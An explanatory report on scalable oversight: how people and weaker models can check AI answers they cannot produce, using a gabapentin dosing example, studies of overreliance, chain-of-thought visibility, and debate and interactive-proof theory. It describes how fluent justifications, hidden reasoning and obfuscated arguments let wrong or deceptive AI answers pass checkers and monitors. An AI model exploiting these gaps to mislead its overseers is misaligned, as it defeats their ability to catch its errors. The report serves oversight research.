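# Making AI reasoning checkable for people who cannot verify the answer

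## What the user sees and what checking requires

People ask AI systems questions they cannot answer themselves, which leaves them poorly placed to judge the replies. Researchers in AI safety and human-computer interaction study how to help them do so. This work is part of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. The main proposals are links to sources, a written account of the reasoning, a debate between two models before a judge, and training that rewards a model for solutions a weaker reader can follow. It is unclear whether any of these helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them agree more often. In this report, a checker is the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept an answer it could not have produced, and a false acceptance is a checker's acceptance of a wrong answer.

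Suppose a 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys asks a chatbot whether her dose of gabapentin is right. Gabapentin treats nerve pain. The kidneys remove the drug from the body, so doctors lower the dose as kidney function falls. The chatbot gives her a daily dose, three links and a paragraph of reasoning that uses her latest blood test to estimate her kidney function, then uses that estimate to find a dose range.

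She can open the links and see whether the pages exist, whether they concern her drug, and whether any gives the dose in the reply. She can also compare the blood value in the paragraph with the one on her lab report. She will struggle to tell whether the pages apply to someone with her six other prescriptions, or whether a pharmacist would have estimated her kidney function with a different formula. She also has no claim to look up if the paragraph leaves out something important.

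Chatbots do get this kind of question wrong. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study using real patient data from geriatric care, reported quality scores ranging from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot. Quality fell as kidney function declined and the number of drugs rose, so the patients with most reason to ask were likely to get the worst answers. About a third of US adults (32%) had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported that nearly all who use chatbots this way find the information helpful, though a wrong answer can feel helpful too. Some disputes have reached the courts. Tanatarova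 (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes a suit by the family of a Seattle woman who died after tapering off her epilepsy medication. The family alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice.

### Solving, checking and trusting

To solve the problem, the patient would have to work out the dose herself from her kidney function, her other drugs and the prescribing rules. To check a dose that someone else has worked out, she goes through the steps one at a time to see whether each holds. Trusting means deciding whether to act on the answer, and she can do that without examining any of the steps, based on the chatbot's reputation or because it was right last time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on an older distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. A patient can distrust the chatbot and still take the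 dose because the pharmacy is closed. If the dose is wrong, taking it is overreliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong.

Trust without checking is often reasonable. If the patient knew that her chatbot answers nineteen out of twenty dosing questions correctly, she would have a good reason to trust its answers. But she would have the same reason to trust the wrong one. To identify it, she needs something that differs between right and wrong answers. This is why researchers score a checker's verdicts on right and wrong answers separately. With a single combined score, someone who accepts every answer would look like a good judge whenever the model is usually right.

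Checking can be much easier than solving. *Checking is easier than finding?* (Bonato, 2018) gives sudoku as an example. A hard grid may take an hour to fill in, but anyone who can count to nine can confirm a finished one by checking each row, column and box for repeats. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify NP, and the class whose solutions are easy to find P.

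Problems in NP are a poor sample for judging whether checking is easier in general, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For some other problems, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

The evidence from hard mathematics is fairly encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended problems and then judged their own solutions step by step, with human annotators supplying the correct verdicts. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that passed every step would score the same on both measures, because it would agree with the annotators only on the steps it had got right. A higher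 score for judging therefore means that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

A diagnosis is harder to check than a proof. To reject "this is a migraine", the checker has to know what else causes such headaches and which signs distinguish those causes, which is most of what a doctor needs to make the diagnosis. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the general point that some false claims take essentially the same expertise to catch as the correct answer takes to produce. Even expertise may not be enough to check a forecast. A reader can follow every step of an argument that a drug trial has a 70% chance of success and find nothing wrong, and the trial's failure a year later would hardly show that the 70% was a mistake.

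The dosing answer is harder to check than the sudoku but easier than the diagnosis. The user can check its arithmetic and quotations, but can't detect most of its omissions.

Checkers also have limited time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written text with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a checker who examines 5. If the checker picks the 5 at random, the chance of missing both false claims is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or about 76%. Finding no errors in the 5 should therefore raise the checker's confidence only slightly. Someone who began with even odds between no false claims and two should end up only about 57% confident that the text has none. To have a 90% chance of examining at least one false claim, the checker would have to go through 27 of the 40.

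A check can also pass without confirming the claim that matters. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim as a paper words it from the artefact that a tool runs. When a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but it may differ from the theorem stated in the paper's text. Our patient has the same problem if she opens a link and finds her dose listed, but in a table for people with healthy kidneys.

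### Four levels of access to reasoning

A checker can examine only the reasoning that is available, and "reasoning" can mean several different things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four levels, from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it. The first is the computation itself, the numerical activity inside the network, which researchers can probe if they have the model's files. The second is the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The third is a processed version of that text, usually a summary, which a company may release in its place. The fourth is the explanation written for the user, such as the paragraph beneath the patient's dose.

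Information can be lost at each step between the model's computation and what the user reads. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), frontier models performed consequential computation that left no readable trace in the text they wrote. A summary of that text can drop hedges, false starts and corrections that might have shown a reader the model was unsure, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The explanation for the user may prioritize clarity, company policy or persuasion over accurately reporting the reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that summaries and explanations lose information in these ways, but their experiments cover only the internal computation and the raw text.

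Ordinary users mostly see the summary and the explanation, if they see any reasoning at all. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A second model processes the summary, and newer Claude models return that summary only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning from developers and supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for Gemini models, which return only the final answer by default. Developers' own products may show users less than the developers receive. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files the maker has published, can read the raw reasoning.

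Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning text and showed only some details of the reasoning in ChatGPT. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected because, as a developer, he wanted to know how a model had handled his prompts. He interpreted one of OpenAI's reasons as a wish to stop rivals from training on the text. Anthropic says it summarizes the thinking to prevent misuse.

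"Displayed reasoning" means any reasoning shown to the user, whether the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. Experiments have found plausible reasoning that left out factors that influenced the model's answer.

Even with full access, a checker can misjudge what it reads. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about whether the code had a security flaw, that model's answer and a reference answer. In one case, the model under review wrongly argued that null characters, which mark the end of text in the C language, would make the program set aside too little memory. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviews rejected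 it. Over the whole test, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it overused the verdict "partially correct".

### What each proposal asks the user to check

A citation attaches a source, usually a link, to a sentence in the answer. The user is meant to check citation support, which is whether the cited page states what the sentence claims. Biswas and Lin distinguish a link, which the user can open, from wording such as "according to the agency's official notice", which sounds like evidence but gives the user nothing to open.

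With grounding in retrieval, the system fetches documents for the question, and the model answers from those instead of from memory alone. The user then has to check the answer against the documents, which is less work than checking an open-ended set of claims. *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains this for AI study materials that an expert compares with the course's own texts. The answer can still be bad if the model misreports the documents or accurately reports an outdated one, such as an old dosing table.

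The user checks displayed reasoning by asking whether each premise is true and whether each step follows from the ones before it. Our patient could redo the division in her paragraph, and she could also notice that it uses last year's blood test.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one attacks the other's answer. The judge has to check the disputed point, which may be a small part of the whole answer. The main argument for debate is that the judge can confirm an error an opponent has pointed out by looking in one place, whereas ruling out errors in a long answer requires checking all of it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

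In a prover-verifier game, which takes place during training, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to tell correct ones from deceptive ones. The goal is to make solutions legible, meaning easy for a checker to follow and judge correctly, in the hope that people can also judge solutions that a weak model can. The user then checks the finished solution line by line, much as they would check displayed reasoning, but mistakes should be easier to see.

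### Convincing wrong answers

A wrong answer can come with links, numbered steps and a confident rebuttal, just as a right one can. These features make an answer easier to check, but to a reader who does not check it, they look like signs of care. If the patient's dose is wrong, a tidy paragraph with three links may make her more likely to take it than a bare number would.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied error verifiability, which is how far a model's justification helps a checker tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They tracked it through the training of two small open models, using other AI models as the checkers. One training stage was preference optimisation, which steers a model towards replies that raters prefer. On school arithmetic problems, the checkers accepted some wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. One model's justifications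 led them to reject about 72% of these answers before preference optimisation, but only about 60% after it. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing had removed cues to the errors. They also compared seven models of different strengths. The most accurate tended to score among the lowest on error verifiability, and the losses were concentrated on wrong answers.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so fewer errors may reach its users even if the checker catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the checker catches 14, so 6 errors get through. If a better model gets 4 wrong and the checker catches 2, only 2 get through, although the checker's catch rate has dropped from 70% to 50%. That is better for someone who asks a hundred small questions. But the patient has only one question, and if the better model gets it wrong, she is less likely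 to find out.

This problem may be worse with some aids than with others. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a model-written explanation. Both the passages and the explanations made them faster, but with explanations they relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple tasks, while the full document may lead to more accurate verdicts on complex ones.

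## Measuring better judgment apart from greater agreement

A checker can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, so it depends only on the bottom row. False rejection, or underreliance, can also do harm, since a patient who refuses a correct dose may go untreated.

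Overall accuracy counts both accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as correct, so someone who accepts everything can score well when most answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, that person scores 90% and catches no errors. A more careful checker who accepts 80 of the 90 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones scores lower, at 88%.

An aid can look helpful just because it makes a checker accept more answers, when most of those answers are right. Suppose a checker accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without the aid, and 85% and 60% with it. On 100 answers, 90 of them right, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 80.5%, but false acceptances also rise, from 4 to 6. Signal detection theory separates a checker's ability to tell right from wrong from their general willingness to accept. The usual index of ability, d′, converts each acceptance rate into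 a position on the normal curve and subtracts the position for wrong answers from the position for right ones. Here d′ is about 0.78 both with and without the aid, so the checker accepts more answers but is no better at telling right from wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Its estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. The net gain was about 3 points because the AI was usually right, and there would have been almost no gain if it had been right half the time. People did show some discernment. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

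### What the common measures miss

Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors rate their trust after each of 30 diagnoses made with a simulated assistant. The doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust went with more acceptance of both right and wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same pattern when people used a chatbot to look up information. An aid that raises trust ratings may therefore also raise false acceptance.

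People also follow advisers they rate poorly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for assigned answers. In one group the AI was wrong on the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer on the fifth question, which was one they were unsure about. The researchers put the chance of switching by guesswork at about 40%, so some would have switched anyway.

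Acceptance is a better measure than trust, but it includes answers the person would have given without the AI, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Researchers therefore often ask for the person's own answer first, then count switches to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this method in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Some researchers also split the count by whether the AI was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and correct AI reliance as switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

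This definition of overreliance leaves out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, although those are false acceptances too. It also works best for people who can attempt the question. The patient asking about gabapentin, for example, could only guess at a dose before seeing the chatbot's answer.

Someone who rejects every answer has a false acceptance rate of zero, so this rate needs to be reported alongside the acceptance rate for correct answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported a similar pair of rates for questions from the US law school admission test. With the best form of support, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones.

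Chatbots make all these counts harder because people's responses to them are not always clearly acceptances or rejections. Ibrahim and colleagues note that someone might accept a chatbot's argument but ignore its recommendation, or absorb its framing of a problem over several turns.

Researchers also ask checkers how confident they are in their verdicts. A checker is well calibrated if the verdicts they hold with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a checker can be well calibrated without being able to find errors. If 90% of a model's answers are right, someone who accepts each one with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and catches no errors. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, talking to the AI about the fifth question raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In *Looks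 Fine to Me* (2026), people who had missed a hidden defect in an AI agent's work were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome did not correct their confidence in the next round.

### Comparison conditions

To measure the effect of an aid, such as an explanation, a study needs at least three groups or rounds that differ in one respect at a time. In the first, people answer alone. In the second, they see the AI's answer, and in the third, they see the answer with the aid. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the answer, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the aid. If a study compares only the first and third, researchers may attribute the answer's effect to the aid.

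A study must also test the aid on wrong answers and report results for right and wrong answers separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why. It tested people on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, including 76 that the AI had answered wrongly. One form of assistance made people much more accurate than they were unaided when the AI was right, but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

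*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has a fairly complete design. One group saw only the question and the AI's answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or an explanation giving arguments on both sides. Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, so question difficulty could not explain differences between groups on those four.

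### A balanced measure

Zhu and colleagues, whose work on error verifiability came up in the previous section, combine these ideas in a measure called v_bal, for balanced verifiability. A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four cells:

- FP (false positive): a wrong answer that the rater accepted
- TN (true negative): a wrong answer that the rater rejected
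- FN (false negative): a right answer that the rater rejected
- TP (true positive): a right answer that the rater accepted

A rater then judges the answers with their justifications. Each cell's score, v, is the share of these new verdicts that are correct, and v_bal is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Each cell counts for a quarter, however many answers it holds. The table gives the result for a rater who accepts every answer after reading the justifications, a rater who ignores them and repeats the first verdict, and a real case that uses justifications the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote for school arithmetic problems.

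| Cell | Accepts everything | Repeats first verdict | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| TN | 0 | 1 | 0.263 |
| FN | 1 | 0 | 0.950 |
| TP | 1 | 1 | 0.991 |
| **v_bal** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.569** |

If 90% of the answers are right, a rater who accepts everything has an overall accuracy of 90% but a v_bal of 0.5, the same as random guessing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of the arithmetic problems correctly, yet the v_bal for its justifications was only slightly above 0.5 because the raters accepted nearly everything it wrote.

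The raters in that test were three small AI models, since collecting enough human verdicts would have been impractical. To see whether the models could stand in for people, the researchers recruited 19 university students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With roughly 140 verdicts in each condition, the difference is about four verdicts. That is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

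These students had also passed a screening test for spotting errors in such solutions, so they were not the people who most need help. When the AI raters had to answer immediately, seeing the justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. This suggests that justifications help weaker checkers more, although the 55% is low partly because the researchers deliberately filled half the set with answers that immediate AI verdicts got wrong.

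Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between the AI raters and the students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for bare answers, when the AI raters could reason first, and 0.50 for answers with justifications. They call this high, but raters this accurate would often agree even if their mistakes were unrelated. With half the answers wrong, unrelated mistakes would give a kappa of about 0.47 for the bare answers and 0.43 for the justified ones. The AI raters were about as accurate as the students, but these kappas are weak evidence that both groups accept the same wrong answers.

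### Training, scale and rewriting

Zhu and colleagues conclude that further training and larger models raise accuracy without reliably improving verifiability, but their figures for training are more mixed. For Tulu, an open model with 8 billion parameters, v_bal on school arithmetic rose from 0.74 to 0.85 in the first stage, when the model learned from example answers. It then slipped to 0.84 by the final version, while accuracy rose from 66% to 88%. Almost all of the early gain came from raters becoming much more willing to accept right answers. The raters' scores on wrong answers were lower at the end of training than before it began. Even a balanced average can rise because people accept more answers, so the four cells are worth reading separately.

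The contrast is starker across models. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1, another 8-billion-parameter model, was 78% accurate and had a v_bal of 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was 96% accurate and had a v_bal of 0.57. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was 90% accurate on competition mathematics and had the highest v_bal of the seven models. The comparison is also imperfect because a strong model's few mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where a checker might struggle regardless of the justification. And the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging a justified one, so they may have missed some errors because they judged too quickly.

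The researchers then rewrote the justifications while keeping the answers the same. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording all lowered v_bal on arithmetic and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Making the model sound unsure when its internal confidence was low did no better than making it sound unsure every time.

Two methods did help, and both used information from outside the original justification. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, was for mathematics. A model compared the response with several other responses to the same problem, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to flag the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly by exposing wrong answers. It didn't work reliably on factual questions, where the researchers suspect that comparing responses reveals less about which claims are false.

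For those, they used oracle-rephrase. One model split the justification into separate claims, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marked each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the first model added visible notes beside the doubtful ones. The gains were 0.03 to 0.09. This method needs a fact-checker that knows more than the model being checked, and a user with access to one could ask it the question directly. In both cases, AI models, not people, judged the rewritten justifications.

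### Limits of laboratory studies

Researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves, and planted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into AI-written code and confirm that an AI reviewer missed each one at least some of the time. These bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the natural ones in the study, but the natural ones included only bugs that a person had already caught. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, an AI model wrote contradictions into the papers, and the model's odd wording may make them easier to spot than genuine mistakes.

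Laboratory tasks are also short. The students in the mathematics study had at most four minutes for each verdict and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. The gabapentin patient could take a day over her question and call a pharmacist. But she may never learn whether the chatbot was right, whereas the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study found out after every case. Such feedback makes a large difference. Without it, Jones and colleagues' students followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

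The people and the AI systems may be unrepresentative too. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and 7 simulated the AI. Many participants are paid, and some earn more for accurate verdicts. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study received ten cents for each correct decision, which may encourage them to be careful but does not match the stakes of treating a real patient.

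The most serious limit of these studies may be how many errors they included. Half the answers in the mathematics study were wrong, as were 40% of the AI's answers to the law school questions and about 30% of the simulated assistant's advice to the doctors. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, and this can reverse a result. People with the best support on the law school questions reached 72.5% accuracy, well above the AI's 60%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and people agreed with right answers and recovered from wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would reach about 85%, which is less than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer.

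Those rates might also change, because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blood images. When only 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, and they missed a smaller share when the cells were more common. The students were judging images rather than AI answers, but *Looks Fine to Me* found hints of a similar effect in people checking an AI agent's work. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. A study in which half the answers are wrong may therefore underestimate how often people would accept the errors of a chatbot that gets one question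 in twenty wrong.

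## Theory: what a weak checker can guarantee

An experiment can measure how often its participants accepted the wrong answers they saw, but a future model might write wrong answers that fool people more often. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, can offer a limit on false acceptance that holds for every wrong answer, including one written to deceive. Each limit depends on conditions that someone asking a chatbot a question often can't meet.

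### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Completeness means the verifier will probably accept a true claim if the prover is honest. Soundness means the verifier will probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does. Soundness therefore limits the probability of accepting each individual false claim, whereas the false acceptance rates in experiments are averages over a set of questions.

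*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses Freivalds' check as an example. Suppose a model multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Redoing the multiplication by the school method takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier instead picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them, which takes about 3 million multiplications.

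The two results always match if C is correct, but differ at least half the time if C has even one wrong entry. This is because, with the other random digits fixed, switching the digit that multiplies the wrong entry from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that row, so the results can match for at most one of the two values.

One round therefore passes a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and the chance that ten independent rounds all pass it is at most 1 in 1,024. The prover can't improve these odds, because it must commit to C before the verifier picks r.

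A person doing the arithmetic might reject a correct product by mistake. Suppose she makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, and each mistake makes a correct product look wrong. If she requires a product to pass all ten rounds, she rejects a correct one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Allowing one failed round in ten would cut false rejections to about 9%, but it would raise the maximum chance of accepting a wrong product from 0.1% to 1.1%, even if she made no mistakes on wrong products.

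Few everyday questions come with a test like this. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the strongest results about single provers apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. The main theorems are false once the task includes calls to a black box, such as a human judge whose verdicts follow no known formula. They solve this by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the single prover and extends efficient interactive proofs to some tasks that consult a black box.

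### Debate and the halving argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two provers take turns making short statements to a human judge, and one prover's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about the total of 1,024 payments in a ledger. The true total is 51,200, but Alice says 51,300, and Bob disputes it. Alice must give a total for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to 51,300, so at least one half's total is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds she has committed to the amount of a single payment, say 150, and the judge looks it up and finds 50. The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one payment instead of adding up the whole ledger.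 If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct figures throughout, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct payment.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge tests one number at the end. The judge must be able to see the disputed item, so a debate about how a coin landed is no use if the judge is never shown the coin.

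They also give an everyday example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing to add that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

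The main theoretical result is that a judge watching a debate can settle problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single model that presents an answer and supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, which are those whose solutions are easy to check. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists think it is much larger.

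Go with a limit on the number of turns shows the difference. To prove that Black can win from some position, a single model might have to cover every possible reply by White, and every reply after that. But two perfect players can settle the matter by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. In symbols, the answer is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

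Here q is the question, H is the judge, and each x is a statement by one of the debaters. Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake on the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

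They also intend debate mainly for training. The judge's verdicts determine the models' rewards, and a trained model can then answer questions without a debate. The person who asks may never see an opponent's objections, so any guarantee she gets is about how the model was trained.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the ledger example, Bob can add up each half and see which is wrong, but he may not be able to do the equivalent in other debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method could find them in a useful time.

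To argue that a large number is prime, Alice divides the numbers below it into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose into ten smaller ones. If Alice is wrong about only one range at each level, five levels of guessing would lead Bob to the flaw in about one of every 100,000 debates. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can locate it. Such arguments also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, which would let him find the factors.

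The 2023 reply, doubly-efficient debate, removes the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks that step. An honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

In return, Alice must produce an argument that a person could have checked in full, given enough time, so she can't use this protocol to defend a correct answer that has no such argument. The proofs also assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

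The 2023 paper has a version for judges who disagree. Suppose a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. Alice states the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This works best when the final answer isn't very sensitive to small errors in the judgments. The paper measures sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" on each judgment shifts by up to one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of judgments needed grows with K², and the constant is large. Even with K equal to 1, the printed protocol requires millions of judgments on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than a practical system would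 need, but the theorem doesn't show that a few judgments would be enough.

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 reply, Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong. The debate moves to that smaller claim, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

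Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only pick at random, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point, so she gains very little by hiding flaws.

This protocol makes honest debaters lose some arguments. Bob can attack a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it, so Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one that can survive small doubts. If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, serious flaws in a tenth of the studies wouldn't overturn the majority. But a 50-step proof fails if any step fails, and a 2% doubt about each step can add up to total doubt about the conclusion. The protocol would reject such a proof even if both debaters knew it was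 correct, unless Alice could find a more stable argument for its conclusion.

Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim she makes. She can split a claim into only a few pieces at a time, because the amount of computation the proof allows Bob grows very fast with the number of pieces. With ten pieces, one factor in the formula for that amount is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

The guarantee, which is also an average over many questions, is that training under these rules rewards a model for answering correctly, and that a model that has learned to play optimally will be right on almost all questions. It doesn't ensure that the judge will pick the right side in a particular debate.

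### The judge's workload and mistakes

Human judges have limited time, so theorists also count how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They show that this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit of a million basic logical operations can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. When the verdict depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do much better than logarithmic growth.

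*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of human judgments, and models each one as a single query with a yes-or-no answer. These papers count queries but not the time each one takes, which might be a second or, if the query depends on an unfamiliar definition, an afternoon.

A judge who is reliably wrong about some kinds of question is the more serious problem. Asking more people can average out random disagreement, but it won't help if they all hold the same false belief. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The 2023 paper leaves systematic errors as an open problem.

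*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction, ε, of questions. Alice can then win only if her argument holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong. But it is hard to say which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. A judge might be right about 99.9% of the questions people normally ask, yet wrong about most of those that trained debaters steer towards.

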